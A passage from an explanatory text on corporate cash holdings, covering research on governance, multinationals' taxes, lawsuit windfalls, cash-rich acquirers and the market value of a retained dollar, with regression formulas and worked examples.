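Research spending probably explains more of the increase, which was largest in research-heavy industries. In Dittmar and Mahrt-Smith's sample, the median drug company held cash equal to 16% of sales in 1990 and 104% in 2003. The median rose from 7% to 52% among electronic equipment makers, but only from 1% to 2% among wholesalers. The median drug company's sales also fell from about $1.4 billion to $265 million, which suggests that many small companies had joined the sample. The median ratio can therefore rise a lot even if established firms barely change their behaviour.

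To find out how much of the later increase firm characteristics could explain, Pinkowitz and colleagues estimated a formula for cash holdings in 1998–2000 from firms in 45 countries. They then used it to predict what each firm would have held in the following decade if firms had managed cash the same way. In 2009 and 2010, American firms held on average 1.93% of assets more than the formula predicted, or about a tenth of their cash, while foreign firms held almost exactly what it predicted.

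Firm characteristics account for most of the cash American firms held after the 2008 financial crisis, but they explain a smaller share of the increase. The average cash ratio had risen from about 17.8% in 1998–2000 to 21.3%. If American firms held normal amounts of cash in 1998–2000, more than half of the 3.5-percentage-point increase is unexplained.

The average US cash ratio was slightly lower after the crisis than in 2004–2006, although many commentators saw record hoarding and blamed it on American regulation and uncertainty. The unexplained part of cash holdings did rise, from 1.0% to 1.93% of assets, but Pinkowitz and colleagues found no significant difference between this rise and the one in other advanced countries, which is hard to reconcile with a purely American cause. The US rise was concentrated among the most profitable firms. Pinkowitz and colleagues suggest that these firms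 lacked good investment opportunities, which would make them the kind of firm Jensen worried about, but a firm can also save unusually high profits while it looks for a worthwhile investment.

The long rise also seems to be limited to listed companies. Pinkowitz and colleagues estimated private companies' cash by subtracting the listed total from Federal Reserve figures for all nonfinancial corporations. Between 1990 and 2010, listed companies' cash rose from 5% to almost 12% of their assets, while private companies' cash fell from 4% to 3%. Agency costs could explain part of this gap, because listed companies are more often run by managers who aren't the owners. But the comparison doesn't adjust for differences in size or research spending, so it can't show how much of the gap agency costs explain.

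### Multinationals and foreign profits

Another common explanation for the rise is tax. Until the end of 2017, an American company usually owed US tax on its foreign subsidiaries' profits only when it brought them home. It could postpone the tax by leaving the money with the subsidiary, even if the subsidiary kept it at a bank in New York. Foley, Hartzell, Titman and Twite (2007) found that firms that would have paid more tax on bringing profits home held more cash.

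Multinationals account for the unexplained increase before the crisis. *Multinationals and the High Cash Holdings Puzzle* (Pinkowitz, Stulz and Williamson, 2012) reports that they held about as much cash as comparable domestic firms in the late 1990s, but that by 2009–2010 their holdings were higher by more than 3% of assets. American multinationals also increased their cash relative to foreign ones, as the tax explanation predicts.

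Other results fit the tax explanation less well. In 2004 Congress temporarily cut the tax on foreign profits that companies brought home, but multinationals' cash holdings did not fall. The cut may have been too small, or companies may have moved cash from their subsidiaries to the parent without reducing the total. If tax were the main reason, the multinationals with the largest cash flows should also have accumulated the most cash, because they had more profit to shelter, but they held no more than those with small cash flows.

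Pinkowitz and colleagues found a closer link with research. Multinationals that did no research had no unusual increase in cash compared with domestic firms that did none. Firms that became multinational did not hold more cash afterwards. They already held a lot, which suggests that their reasons for holding cash predated any foreign profits to shelter. Tax may therefore have influenced where multinationals kept their cash more than how much they held. The link with research also fits the St. Louis Fed economists' suggestion that companies had saved part of their cash to pay for later innovation.

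### Whether weakly governed firms hold more

The strongest evidence that weak governance leads firms to hold more cash comes from comparisons between countries. *International Corporate Governance and Corporate Cash Holdings* (Dittmar, Mahrt-Smith and Servaes, 2003) studied more than 11,000 firms in 45 countries. Firms in countries with weak shareholder rights held up to twice as much cash as firms in countries with strong shareholder rights.

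Costly finance does not seem to explain the difference, which grew when Dittmar, Mahrt-Smith and Servaes controlled for capital market development. Firms also held more cash where it was easier to raise money, the opposite of what we would expect if they held it as a precaution. This makes hoarding a more plausible explanation, though countries differ in many other ways that the regressions may not account for.

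Ammann, Oesch and Schmid (2011), in *Cash Holdings and Corporate Governance Around the World*, studied 1,875 firms in 46 countries in 2007 and checked each for up to 64 governance practices, including rules on boards, executive pay, shareholder rights and takeovers. They combined these into eight indices, and on all eight, firms with weaker governance held significantly more cash. The strength of a country's shareholder rights had no significant effect on cash holdings once the regression included the firm's own governance.

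One possible reason is that weak national law affects cash mainly through weaker rules at individual firms. The two studies also used different samples and measures of shareholder rights. Because Ammann and colleagues used data from a single year, they could not test whether a firm's cash falls after its governance improves. A firm that expects hard times might build up cash and neglect governance reforms without either causing the other.

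In the United States, the evidence is mixed and the effects appear to be small. Opler and colleagues found no significant relationship between governance and cash. *Corporate Governance and Firm Cash Holdings in the US* (Harford, Mansi and Maxwell, 2008) found that weakly governed firms held less cash. Pinkowitz and colleagues found that after the financial crisis, firms with many takeover defences had no unexplained cash on average. Their cash had also not risen more than other firms' cash, although the agency explanation predicts that it would.

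Dittmar and Mahrt-Smith found opposite relationships between governance and cash holdings in the same data. In their main regression, better-governed firms hold less cash. In their yearly regressions without firm effects, firms with fewer takeover defences hold more, and so do firms with larger blockholders, although the blockholder result is not statistically significant.

The effect of takeover defences on normal cash is small with either set of coefficients. A quarter of the firms in the sample have seven or fewer defences and a quarter have eleven or more. For the invented company with $50 million of normal cash, cutting defences from eleven to seven lowers normal cash by about 8% with the main coefficients and raises it by about 7% with the yearly ones. Either change is about $4 million or less.

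Neither method establishes which sign is correct. The main regression relies on changes in governance within each firm, but takeover defences rarely change, so relatively few firms determine the result. Cash may also affect governance. A firm with a large cash balance might add defences because it fears a bidder who wants the money, which would make weak governance appear to cause high cash. The yearly regressions do not depend on these rare changes, but they compare firms that may differ in ways the regressions do not control for.

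The cross-country and American results can both be right, because weak governance increases a firm's cash only if it reduces payouts by more than it raises spending. Suppose a firm generates $100 million it does not need, and weak governance reduces its payout from $70 million to $30 million. If managers spend an extra $10 million, the firm ends up with $30 million more cash than it would under good governance. If they spend an extra $50 million, it ends up with $10 million less.

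In a country where shareholders have few rights and hostile takeovers are rare, managers may keep cash for years without much risk of losing it. A large balance is riskier to hold in the United States because it can attract a hostile bidder. American managers who want a larger company also have many firms they could acquire. Weakly governed firms elsewhere may therefore save most of the money they don't pay out, while similar American firms spend it, but only data on their spending could establish this.

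### What else the residual contains

Regression coefficients describe how firms behave, so normal cash is not necessarily the amount that is best for their owners. If every firm held twice as much as it needed, the doubled amount would count as normal and the average excess would be zero. A year effect would also absorb any hoarding common to all firms that year. Pinkowitz and colleagues avoid part of this problem by keeping the formula from the late 1990s, but this assumes that firms held suitable amounts then.

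Including governance among the predictors creates a similar problem. If weakly governed firms hoard cash, the regression will predict more cash for them, and part of the hoarding will count as normal. Dittmar and Mahrt-Smith reached the same conclusions about the value of cash when they removed governance from the regression, as expected, since governance changes the prediction little.

A more serious problem is that the regression omits some of the reasons firms need cash. Dittmar and Mahrt-Smith's main formula has no direct measure of cash-flow risk, although Opler and colleagues found that firms with riskier cash flow hold more cash. Firm effects keep constant differences in risk between firms from distorting the other coefficients. But Dittmar and Mahrt-Smith leave these effects out of normal cash, so any extra cash a firm always holds because of its risk counts as excess.

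They made this choice because of firms such as Microsoft, whose excess cash by their measure grew from 37% of sales in 1990 to 151% in 2003. If they had counted Microsoft's firm effect as part of its normal cash, its residuals would have averaged zero over the period, and a firm that hoarded constantly would never have appeared to hoard. They therefore treat the whole firm effect as excess cash, arguing that operating needs change enough over time for the other predictors to capture them.

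This argument is weaker for a company whose need for cash is permanent. Suppose a drug company had sales of $265 million in 2003 and cash equal to 104% of sales, the medians for its industry that year. If its other assets equalled its sales, its market-to-book ratio was 3 and it otherwise resembled the invented company above, the formula would put its normal cash at $19 million. Even if the year effect for 2003 doubled that amount, about 86% of its cash would count as excess, although the company might need most of the money to finish years of clinical trials.

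Excess cash also tends to last. Of the firms with positive excess cash in one year, 85.4% still had it a year later and 78.4% three years later. If excess cash were random from year to year, both figures would be about 52%, the share of all observations that were positive. Persistent hoarding would explain this, but so would a permanent need that the formula omits. Counting the firm effect as excess also creates some persistence, since that effect is the same every year.

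Some evidence suggests that omitted needs for cash matter. The median market-to-book ratio was 2.08 among firms with positive excess cash and 1.40 among the rest. Some of this gap arises because the market value includes the cash while the book value does not, but typical holdings are too small to explain most of it. Many firms that appear to have too much cash are therefore ones that investors expect to grow, and these have some of the best reasons to hold it.

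A permanent need for cash causes less bias in Dittmar and Mahrt-Smith's estimate of the value of excess cash, because they compare each firm with its own past. But they still use the level of excess cash to choose which firms to study, so their sample would include the drug company as a firm with more cash than it needs.

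## What cash-rich firms did with the money

Cash that a firm does not need costs its owners little until managers spend it, so several researchers have studied what firms did with the cash they had built up. The ideal experiment would give cash at random to firms with nothing worthwhile to spend it on. Blanchard, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer (1994), in *What do firms do with cash windfalls?*, came close to this by studying firms that had won lawsuits.

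### Eleven firms that won lawsuits

Blanchard and colleagues searched newspaper indexes for 1980–1986 and found 110 companies that had won or lost legal awards. They dropped every case where the award might have changed the firm's investment opportunities, for example because the firm still made the product in dispute. They also required the award to be at least roughly equal to a normal year's operating income. After they removed the losers and firms with missing records, eleven winners remained. The median award was $8.9 million after tax and legal fees, equal to 22% of the firm's assets. The largest by far was the $2.3 billion that the oil company Pennzoil won from Texaco.

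These firms had poor prospects. The median firm's shares and debts were together worth only 52% of the book value of its assets, which suggests that investors expected low returns from further investment. Managers who served their shareholders would have paid out most of the money. The table shows what the firms did with it in the following years.

| What the firm did | Median, as a share of the award |
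|---|---|
| Bought other businesses | 101% |
| Raised its annual investment in plant and equipment | 6% |
| Raised dividends | 0% |
| Bought back more shares than before | 15% |
| Gave its top three executives more cash pay | 16% |
| Increased its long-term debt | 15% |

The uses of the money add up to more than the award, partly because firms also borrowed and partly because the first row includes acquisitions they might have made anyway. The median firm may also differ from row to row.

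The median firm paid out 29% of its award in extra dividends and buybacks combined. Two firms, Berkey Photo and Howell, paid out more than they had won, but much of that money went to particular shareholders. Howell bought out members of the founder's family and another investor with a 25% stake, while the chief executive's holding rose from 30% to 53%. Berkey paid more than the market price to buy out its largest shareholder, which had been planning to raise its stake to 45%. Such a buyback returns cash, but it also removes the investor with the strongest reason to monitor managers, and the remaining shareholders bear the cost of any premium.

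Several acquisitions were unrelated to the firm's existing business. DASA, a former maker of telephone equipment, bought oil wells and a debt-collection business, and sold two of its three new businesses within two years. UNC Resources, a uranium miner, bought a communications carrier and began training pilots.

Blanchard and colleagues compared each firm's value three years later with what it would have been if the firm had instead earned 10% a year on the money it spent on research, equipment and acquisitions. The median firm was worth $31 million less. That is more than three times the median award, because the calculation covers all the firm's spending over the period. It also assumes that the firm would have kept its original value without the spending. If its shares would have become worthless without the spending, the median loss was only about $55,000. The size of the loss therefore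 depends heavily on how fast these firms would have declined anyway.

Firms spent some of the money on closures, which may well have benefited shareholders. Cleaning up its mines and uranium operations cost UNC about 54% of its award, and Conrac, another telecommunications supplier, began a restructuring that cost 96% of its award. A firm short of cash may keep a loss-making plant open because it can't afford the severance pay and clean-up, so extra cash can be valuable even to a firm that ought to shrink.

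Three of the firms made no significant acquisitions, and all three merged with other companies within three years. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that managers can stay independent only by spending a windfall before it attracts a bidder. But three mergers are weak evidence, and one of the three firms, Jamesbury, had spent cash on a new plant and higher dividends.

Because the money came from lawsuits, it is unusually clear that the firms did not raise it to pay for spending they had already planned. However, a sample of eleven firms with poor prospects in the 1980s can show only that managers like those Jensen described exist, not how common they are.

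### Cash-rich acquirers

Acquisitions are easier to study in large numbers because share prices react as soon as a firm announces one. In *Corporate Cash Reserves and Acquisitions*, Harford (1999) found that cash-rich firms were more likely than other firms to attempt acquisitions and to choose targets outside their own line of business. Other bidders were less likely to compete for those targets. Cash-rich bidders lost seven cents of market value for every dollar of excess cash they held, and operating performance declined abnormally after the mergers.

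The seven-cent loss is per dollar of excess cash held, not per dollar spent. A bidder with $200 million of excess cash would lose $14 million, or 14 cents per dollar spent if the acquisition cost $100 million. The seven-cent figure excludes any loss that investors had expected before the announcement, which the share price would already have reflected, so it is not an estimate of the cash discount.

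Lie and Liu, in *Corporate Cash Holdings and Acquisitions*, repeated the test on 2,785 acquisitions of listed companies between 1985 and 2015, compared with 487 between 1977 and 1993 in Harford's sample. They confirmed that the market reacts worse when the acquirer holds more cash, but the relationship depended on how the acquirer paid. When it paid entirely in its own shares, holding an extra 10 percentage points of its assets in cash was associated with a 0.6-point lower announcement return. When it paid entirely in cash, the difference was 0.04 points, which could easily be chance. For deals that mixed the two, the estimate was negative but too imprecise to be informative.

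This fits poorly with Jensen's argument, which predicts the worst results when managers spend the firm's cash. Lie and Liu explain the pattern by what investors infer from the choice of payment. Managers who believe their shares are overpriced would rather pay with shares than with cash. So when a firm with plenty of cash pays in shares, investors have more reason to suspect that the shares are overpriced, and the acquirer's market value falls even if the acquisition itself is sound.

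Studies also disagree about how cash-rich acquirers perform after a deal. Oler (2007), in *Does acquirer cash level predict post-acquisition returns?*, found that acquirers with more cash had lower share returns after the deal and earned less on their operating assets. Lie and Liu found that operating performance improved more at acquirers that had held more cash. The negative announcement effect was stronger in Lie and Liu's sample than in Harford's earlier one, even though changes in American corporate governance might have made later acquisitions better.

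Researchers also disagree about whether cash leads firms to acquire more. Lie and Liu found no such effect, even for acquisitions paid for in cash. Erel, Jang and colleagues (2019) found one in a sample of 47,378 acquisitions in 36 countries between 1997 and 2014, and again acquirers with more cash had lower announcement returns. But acquisitions by cash-rich firms also depended less on the state of the economy, which suggests that cash let them buy when outside finance was expensive, one of the legitimate reasons for holding it.

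Across these samples, investors consistently react worse to acquisitions by firms with more cash. It is much less certain that investors react this way because managers are wasting the cash.

### How weakly governed firms run down their cash

None of these comparisons separates firms by how well shareholders can control managers. Harford, Mansi and Maxwell, who found that weakly governed American firms hold less cash, also found that those with excess cash spend it faster, on acquisitions and capital projects. When these firms return money to shareholders, they tend to choose buybacks over higher dividends. Once a firm raises its dividend, shareholders come to expect the higher amount every year, whereas managers can stop a buyback programme without breaking a promise.

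Dittmar and Mahrt-Smith measured how quickly firms used up excess cash. For every firm with positive excess cash in a given year, they compared its excess cash in each of the next five years with the starting amount. The median firm used up almost 30% of it in five years. The median firm with many takeover defences used up more than half, while the median firm with few defences kept its cash. Splitting the firms by the size of their blockholders' stakes gave a similar but smaller difference.

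Excess cash can also fall without any unusual spending. If a firm's sales grow by half and its cash stays the same, its normal cash rises and its excess shrinks. The comparison also says nothing about what the firms bought. Dittmar and Mahrt-Smith therefore ran a second test, on firms that began a year with excess cash and had less of it at the end. They measured each firm's return on assets, meaning its operating income before depreciation divided by its assets other than cash. With takeover defences as the measure of governance, the result was

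return on assets = −0.09X + 0.07XG + controls

where X is the firm's excess cash at the start of the year as a share of its sales, and G is 1 for firms with few defences and 0 for firms with many. Suppose a firm starts with excess cash equal to 20% of sales. Its predicted return is 1.8 percentage points lower than if it had started with none when it has many defences, but only 0.4 points lower when it has few. With blockholders as the measure, the two figures are 2.2 and 0.4 points. Under either measure, the 0.4 points could be due to chance.

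The test rules out several other explanations by controlling for the firm's size, the share of its assets in plant and equipment, and its governance by itself. It also controls for the firm's return in the previous year, so it does not simply pick out firms that were already unprofitable. Like the regression for normal cash, it includes year and firm effects.

Return on assets is measured in the same year that the firm's cash fell, and the controls do not remove this weakness. A firm that loses a major customer earns less and may also have to draw on its cash to pay its bills. Its low return would then cause the fall in cash rather than result from bad investments. Bad luck alone would not explain why the link is stronger at weakly governed firms, but it could account for part of the decline that Dittmar and Mahrt-Smith attribute to waste.

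The return on assets also tends to fall when a firm invests its cash, even if the investment is good. Suppose a firm has $1 billion in assets other than cash and earns $120 million, a return of 12%. It spends $100 million of cash on a business that earns $10 million a year. Its return falls to 11.8%, or to 10.9% if the new business has not yet contributed any income. The purchase could still be worth more than it cost if investors require a return of less than 10%. If the firm had paid the $100 million to shareholders instead, its return would have stayed at 12%. The gap between the two groups might therefore arise because weakly governed firms invest their excess cash while well-governed firms pay it out. That would fit Jensen's argument, but the gap would not measure how much value the investments destroyed.

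### Firms that kept their cash or lost it to bad years

Opler and colleagues found little evidence that excess cash "burns a hole in management's pockets". Firms with excess cash spent only slightly more on new projects and acquisitions than other firms, and mostly lost the excess to operating losses. In a later summary, *Corporate Cash Holdings* (2001), Opler, Pinkowitz and colleagues add that firms with excess cash also tended to pay more to shareholders, and see this as a sign that managers know about the problem and try to deal with it.

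However, covering operating losses with cash can be prudent or wasteful. A sound airline that uses its savings to survive a recession is following the precautionary theory. A manufacturer that spends ten years of savings keeping factories open to make an obsolete product would have served its shareholders better by closing them and paying out the money. Both companies' accounts would show an operating loss, so Opler and colleagues' result does not rule out waste, although it makes extravagant acquisitions look less important.

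Firms that keep a lot of cash for years seem to run their businesses well. Mikkelson and Partch (2003), in *Do Persistent Large Cash Reserves Hinder Performance?*, studied firms that had held more than a quarter of their assets in cash for five years. These firms' later operating performance was at least as good as that of firms of similar size in the same industry, and that of firms with a similar tendency to hold cash.

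How firms entered the sample may partly explain this result. A firm that spent its cash on a disastrous acquisition in the third year would probably have fallen below the 25% threshold and dropped out, as would a firm that used up its cash to cover losses. The firms that remained had managers who had not yet spent the money and businesses that had not needed it. Their performance shows that a large cash balance need not make a firm inefficient, but it is little evidence of what happens when managers start to spend.

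Tax and low interest can reduce the value of idle cash even while the rest of the business prospers, so good operating performance also doesn't mean that shareholders gained from leaving their money in the firm. Lee and Powell examined this directly in *Excess cash holdings and shareholder value*, using 5,876 annual observations of non-financial firms listed in Australia. They counted a firm's cash as excessive when it exceeded the amount predicted from the firm's characteristics by more than one and a half times the normal variation in that firm's own cash. They separated firms whose excess lasted only one year at a time from firms that had it for at least two years in a row.

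An additional dollar of cash was worth $1.04 to shareholders in the first year of excess but only $0.76 after three consecutive years. By the end of the third year, shares of firms with persistent excess cash had also done significantly worse than those of similar firms without it. Lee and Powell attribute this to agency costs and argue that investors can tell firms saving for an investment from firms hoarding cash.

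Other explanations are possible. Persistent holders had higher and steadier operating cash flows, so they needed a reserve less, and another dollar would have been worth less to them even under ideal managers. They also had higher market-to-book ratios but invested no more than firms that held excess cash only briefly. Lee and Powell infer that the persistent holders were missing good opportunities. But a high ratio can also mean that investors had been too optimistic, in which case the shares would later perform poorly whatever managers did with the cash.

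Some of the spending can also be hard to see on the balance sheet. Duchin, Gilbert and colleagues (2017) found in *Precautionary Savings with Risky Assets* that American industrial firms put about 40% of their financial portfolios into risky assets, including corporate bonds, shares and mortgage-backed securities. These holdings were concentrated in poorly governed firms and in firms with large portfolios and no difficulty raising money. If a firm moves $100 million from Treasury bills into other companies' shares, a researcher who counts both as liquid assets would classify the firm as having kept its cash.

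### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from which firms researchers chose to follow. Suppose 1,000 firms each have $100 million of excess cash. One hundred each spend it all on acquisitions worth $70 million, 200 use it all to cover operating losses, and 700 keep it. A researcher who studies only the acquirers finds that they waste 30 cents of every dollar. One who studies all 1,000 firms finds that an average of $10 million per firm went to acquisitions and $20 million to operating losses. One who waits five years and examines only the firms that still have their cash finds no waste.

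In this example, acquisitions waste an average of $3 million per firm, or three cents per dollar of excess cash. An investor who could not tell the firms apart in advance would discount the cash by that amount, before allowing for taxes or the operating losses. The average across all firms with excess cash, including those that do nothing with it, is therefore the best predictor of a typical discount. The firms studied by Blanchard and colleagues and the acquirers studied by Harford better indicate how bad the worst cases can be.

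Lawsuit awards also differ from most excess cash in their source. An award arrives all at once, often at a firm whose managers had not planned for it. Most excess cash builds up gradually from profits, and Opler and colleagues found that firms with a lot of it had mostly accumulated it this way. Managers who have saved for years have shown some willingness to leave the money alone, and they may have a purpose for it. Their firms are also usually more profitable than the median lawsuit winner, whose operating income was 1% of sales. The share of the awards that reached shareholders is therefore a poor estimate of what would happen to an ordinary firm's savings.

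Governance explains some of the remaining differences. Opler and colleagues average across firms with strong and weak shareholder control. If weakly governed firms spend their excess cash and well-governed firms keep it, as Dittmar and Mahrt-Smith found, the average increase in spending can be small even when the weakly governed firms spend a lot.

### Reading a falling balance

At a weakly governed firm, a falling cash balance can be a worse sign than a high one. Suppose three firms each reduce their cash from $500 million to $200 million. One pays out the $300 million as a special dividend, another spends it on a business in an unfamiliar industry, and the third uses it to cover operating losses. A regression would show the same fall in excess cash at all three if their normal cash had not changed, but only the first firm's shareholders are certain to have received the money.

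A firm's annual cash-flow statement shows which of these happened, because it lists dividends, buybacks, acquisitions, capital expenditure and the cash that operations produced or used. The details of large purchases also matter, since the lawsuit winners' acquisitions failed most often when they were in new industries, and some of their buybacks strengthened managers' control.

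## What stock prices imply about a retained dollar

A firm's share price depends partly on what investors expect managers to do with the cash they retain, so a discount for waste can appear years before managers waste any money. Some researchers look for this discount by comparing firms' market value with the cash they hold, and others by comparing the return on a firm's shares over a year with the change in its cash.

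### Market value and the level of cash

The level method builds on valuation regressions that Eugene Fama and Kenneth French published in 1998. The 2005 working paper by Dittmar and Mahrt-Smith uses the formula

V/A = b₁X + b₂XG + b₃G + controls

where V is the market value of a firm's shares plus the book value of its liabilities, and A is its assets other than cash. X is excess cash as a share of sales. G is 1 for the best-governed third of firms and 0 for the worst-governed third. The controls are the firm's size, its cash flow, the share of plant and equipment in its assets, and year and firm effects. Because of the firm effects, b₁ and b₂ show whether a company is worth more in the years when it has more excess cash.

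Dittmar and Mahrt-Smith applied the formula to firms with positive excess cash. When they measured governance by blockholders, b₁ was 0.86 and b₂ was 2.46, so each unit of excess cash added 0.86 units of value at a firm with small blockholders and 3.32 units at a firm with large ones, almost four times as much. When they used takeover defences instead, excess cash added about three times as much value at well-governed firms as at poorly governed ones. It added 75% more at well-governed firms when they used the stakes of public pension funds.

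These units aren't dollars, because the formula divides value by assets but excess cash by sales. Dittmar and Mahrt-Smith also ran a version that divides both by assets other than cash, and its coefficients do translate directly into dollars:

| Measure of governance | Value of a dollar of excess cash, poorly governed firms | Value of a dollar of excess cash, well-governed firms |
|---|---|---|
| Blockholders | $3.46 | $4.62 |
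| Takeover defences | $3.21 | $7.30 |

No plausible saving on outside finance could make a dollar in a bank account worth $7.30. A more likely explanation is that good news raises a firm's value and its cash together. Suppose a drug company's new treatment does well in trials. Investors add $200 million to its market value, and the company responds by selling $50 million of new shares. If the controls miss that its prospects have improved, each dollar of new cash will appear to have added several dollars of value.

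Dittmar and Mahrt-Smith tried to prevent this by removing the influence of investment opportunities when they calculated excess cash. But they predicted those opportunities from past sales growth and research spending, which would not reveal a successful trial. They also allowed for firms that sell shares when prices are high, and their conclusions did not change.

An error of this kind distorts comparisons between firms less than it distorts the dollar values themselves. If it adds the same amount to the value of cash in both groups of firms, the difference between them is still correct, but the ratio is not. The ratio also varies widely with the method. Large blockholders raise the value of excess cash almost fourfold when excess cash is measured as a share of sales, but only by a third when it is a share of assets.

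Another difficulty is what causes good governance, since investors may buy large stakes in firms that are already changing for other reasons. Dittmar and Mahrt-Smith therefore repeated the test with each firm's governance fixed at its level in the first year of data, and good governance still roughly doubled the value of excess cash. Using the first-year level prevents later changes in a firm's value from influencing its governance score, but it doesn't rule out differences that existed from the start. For example, firms with few takeover defences might also have been in faster-growing industries.

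The coefficient on governance alone also fits poorly with the view that blockholders make cash-rich firms more valuable. It is −0.62 in the blockholder regression, so large blockholders raise a firm's predicted value only when its excess cash exceeds about 25% of sales. The median firm with positive excess cash holds 14% of sales. Dittmar and Mahrt-Smith give this coefficient little weight because governance changes slowly and may depend on the firm's value.

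Dittmar and Mahrt-Smith found that among firms with less cash than the model predicts, each dollar had a very high value and governance made no significant difference to it. This fits the theory of cash holdings well. If these firms were raising money, they would use an extra dollar only to avoid the cost of outside finance. Dittmar and Mahrt-Smith suggest that managers who are short of cash have little room to waste it, but add that governance could also have opposite effects that cancel out.

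### Stock returns and changes in cash

Faulkender and Wang (2006), in *Corporate Financial Policy and the Value of Cash*, developed the return method, which compares changes in value with changes in cash. It has since become the more common of the two methods.

Suppose a company's shares are worth $1 billion at the start of a year, and its cash grows by $50 million during the year. Its shares return 11%, while those of similar companies return 7%. Shareholders have gained $40 million more than they would have from the similar companies. If nothing else unusual happened to the company, the market valued each new dollar of cash at 80 cents.

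Other things usually do happen, so the method uses a regression to allow for them:

r − R = b₀ + b₁ΔC + b₂ΔE + b₃ΔN + b₄ΔRD + b₅ΔI + b₆ΔD + b₇C + b₈L + b₉F + b₁₀(C × ΔC) + b₁₁(L × ΔC) + error

Here r is the return on the firm's shares over the year, and R is the return on a portfolio of similar shares. ΔC is the change in the firm's cash over the year, and C is its cash at the start of the year. Researchers divide every dollar amount by the market value of the firm's shares at the start of the year. Both sides are then fractions of the same sum, so b₁ is in dollars of market value per dollar of cash.

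The comparison portfolio is one of 25 that Fama and French formed by sorting firms by size and by book value relative to market value. Comparing a firm's return with the portfolio's removes share price movements unrelated to the firm's cash. If small companies' shares all rise by 20% in a year, a small company that saved money should not appear to have gained 20% from saving.

The table explains the other terms.

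| Term | What it measures | Why the equation includes it |
|---|---|---|
| ΔE | Change in earnings before interest | A good year raises both cash and the share price |
| ΔN | Change in assets other than cash | A firm that buys a factory has less cash but owns something else of value |
| ΔRD | Change in research spending | Cutting research saves cash now but may reduce later profits |
| ΔI | Change in interest payments | Borrowing brings in cash but also gives lenders a larger claim |
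| ΔD | Change in dividends | Dividends use up cash and may tell investors something about future profits |
| C | Cash at the start of the year | Cash-rich firms may have unusual returns whether or not their cash changes |
| L | Debt as a share of debt plus the market value of shares | Heavily indebted firms may also have unusual returns |
| F | Net money raised from shareholders and lenders | New finance adds to cash, and the decision to raise it may be news to investors |
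| C × ΔC | Starting cash times the change in cash | Another dollar may be worth less to a firm that already has plenty |
| L × ΔC | Debt ratio times the change in cash | Part of another dollar may go to lenders |

The return method avoids some of the problems of the level method. A famous brand may make a firm worth far more than the book value of its assets, but the brand affects the return only if the brand's value changes during the year. Faulkender and Wang also argue that their method is less vulnerable to the problem that a firm's cash and its market value influence each other.

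But the method assumes that the change in cash came as a surprise. If the company in the example had announced the year before that it would save $30 million, the opening share price would already have included that money. Only the other $20 million would have been a surprise. At 80 cents per dollar, it would have added $16 million to market value. A researcher who divided that $16 million by the full $50 million would value each dollar at 32 cents.

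The return method also measures the value of total cash. Dittmar and Mahrt-Smith explain that using it for excess cash would make little sense, because excess cash also changes whenever a firm's normal cash does. A fall in sales, for example, raises excess cash by lowering normal cash, but it affects the share price for other reasons.

### The average estimate

Because the equation contains two interaction terms, the value of another dollar depends on how much cash and debt a firm already has:

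marginal value of cash = b₁ + b₁₀C + b₁₁L

Researchers usually report this value for a firm with average cash and average debt. Faulkender and Wang's estimate for such a firm is $0.94. Dittmar and Mahrt-Smith applied the same equation to 13,074 annual observations of American firms between 1990 and 2003. In their sample, the average firm started the year with cash equal to 12% of the market value of its shares and had a debt ratio of 23%. Their coefficients give

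1.72 + 0.43 × 0.12 − 2.06 × 0.23 ≈ 1.30

or about $1.30 for another dollar of cash. Dittmar and Mahrt-Smith report $1.29, and the difference comes from rounding.

The two averages come from the same equation but differ by 35 cents. Dittmar and Mahrt-Smith needed governance data, which limited their sample to fewer, larger firms and a shorter, more recent period. In theory, cash should be worth less at larger firms because they usually have easier access to finance. The period may explain more of the gap, since Thomas Bates, Ching-Hung Chang and Jianxin Chi (2018) found that the estimated value of cash has risen over time. If so, both averages might be right for their own periods.

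Growth in research spending and cash-flow risk led firms to hold more cash, and probably also made each dollar of it more valuable. A rise in the estimated value therefore does not necessarily mean that managers have become more careful with money.

Neither average is evidence that firms waste cash. The $0.94 estimate implies a six-cent discount, which a small payout tax alone could explain, and the $1.29 estimate implies no discount. Later researchers have therefore mostly used the method to compare different kinds of firms.

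### How the estimate varies with cash, debt and access to finance

Faulkender and Wang found that the marginal value of cash is lower at firms that already hold more of it, and Lee and Powell found the same in Australia. This pattern fits the precautionary theory, but it also fits Jensen's argument, since managers with large balances have more to waste, so it isn't evidence for one explanation over the other. The pattern doesn't appear in Dittmar and Mahrt-Smith's sample, where the coefficient on starting cash is positive and could easily be due to chance.

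Debt also lowers the estimate. For a firm with average cash in Dittmar and Mahrt-Smith's sample, their coefficients imply that another dollar is worth about $1.77 if the firm has no debt and $0.74 if debt is half of its total value. Kisser (2010), in *Do all-equity firms destroy value by holding cash?*, reports that nearly one in five large American public corporations had only equity finance in 2006, and that these companies held almost twice as much cash as the average firm. A firm without debt should usually find it easy to borrow, so it is hard to see why another dollar of cash should be worth $1.77 to so many of them. The straight-line relationship in the equation may be unreliable for firms with unusually little debt.

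Cash is also worth less at firms with better access to capital markets, which suggests that investors recognise the benefits of holding it. Faulkender and Wang found that cash is worth less at firms that pay out more through dividends than through buybacks. Tax is a natural explanation, since shareholders usually pay less tax on a buyback. A discount on cash at a firm that pays regular dividends might therefore have nothing to do with its managers.

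Using Faulkender and Wang's regressions, Dasgupta, Li and Li (2022) calculated in *The Marginal Value of Cash: Structural Estimates from a Model with Financing and Agency Frictions* that the market value of a retained dollar ranges from $0.45 to $1.15 across the groups of firms they examined. A low value in one group may reflect debt, tax, ample cash or easy access to finance, so researchers looking for waste have to compare firms that are alike in these respects.

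### Takeover defences and blockholders

To measure the effect of governance, Dittmar and Mahrt-Smith added one more interaction term to the return equation, G × ΔC. With takeover defences as the measure, the working paper's coefficients for a poorly governed firm with average cash and debt give

0.65 + 0.83 × 0.12 − 1.63 × 0.22 ≈ 0.39

The coefficient on the new term is 1.16, so another dollar is worth $1.16 more at a well-governed firm, about $1.55 in total. The table shows the values Dittmar and Mahrt-Smith report, which differ slightly from these because of rounding, and those in the 2007 journal article. The article's abstract gives the values for poorly governed firms, and Halford and colleagues quote those for well-governed ones.

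| Measure and version | Poorly governed | Well governed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover defences, 2005 | $0.38 | $1.54 | $1.16 |
| Takeover defences, 2007 | $0.42 | $1.62 | $1.20 |
| Blockholders, 2005 | $0.87 | $1.23 | $0.36 |
| Blockholders, 2007 | $0.88 | $1.27 | $0.39 |

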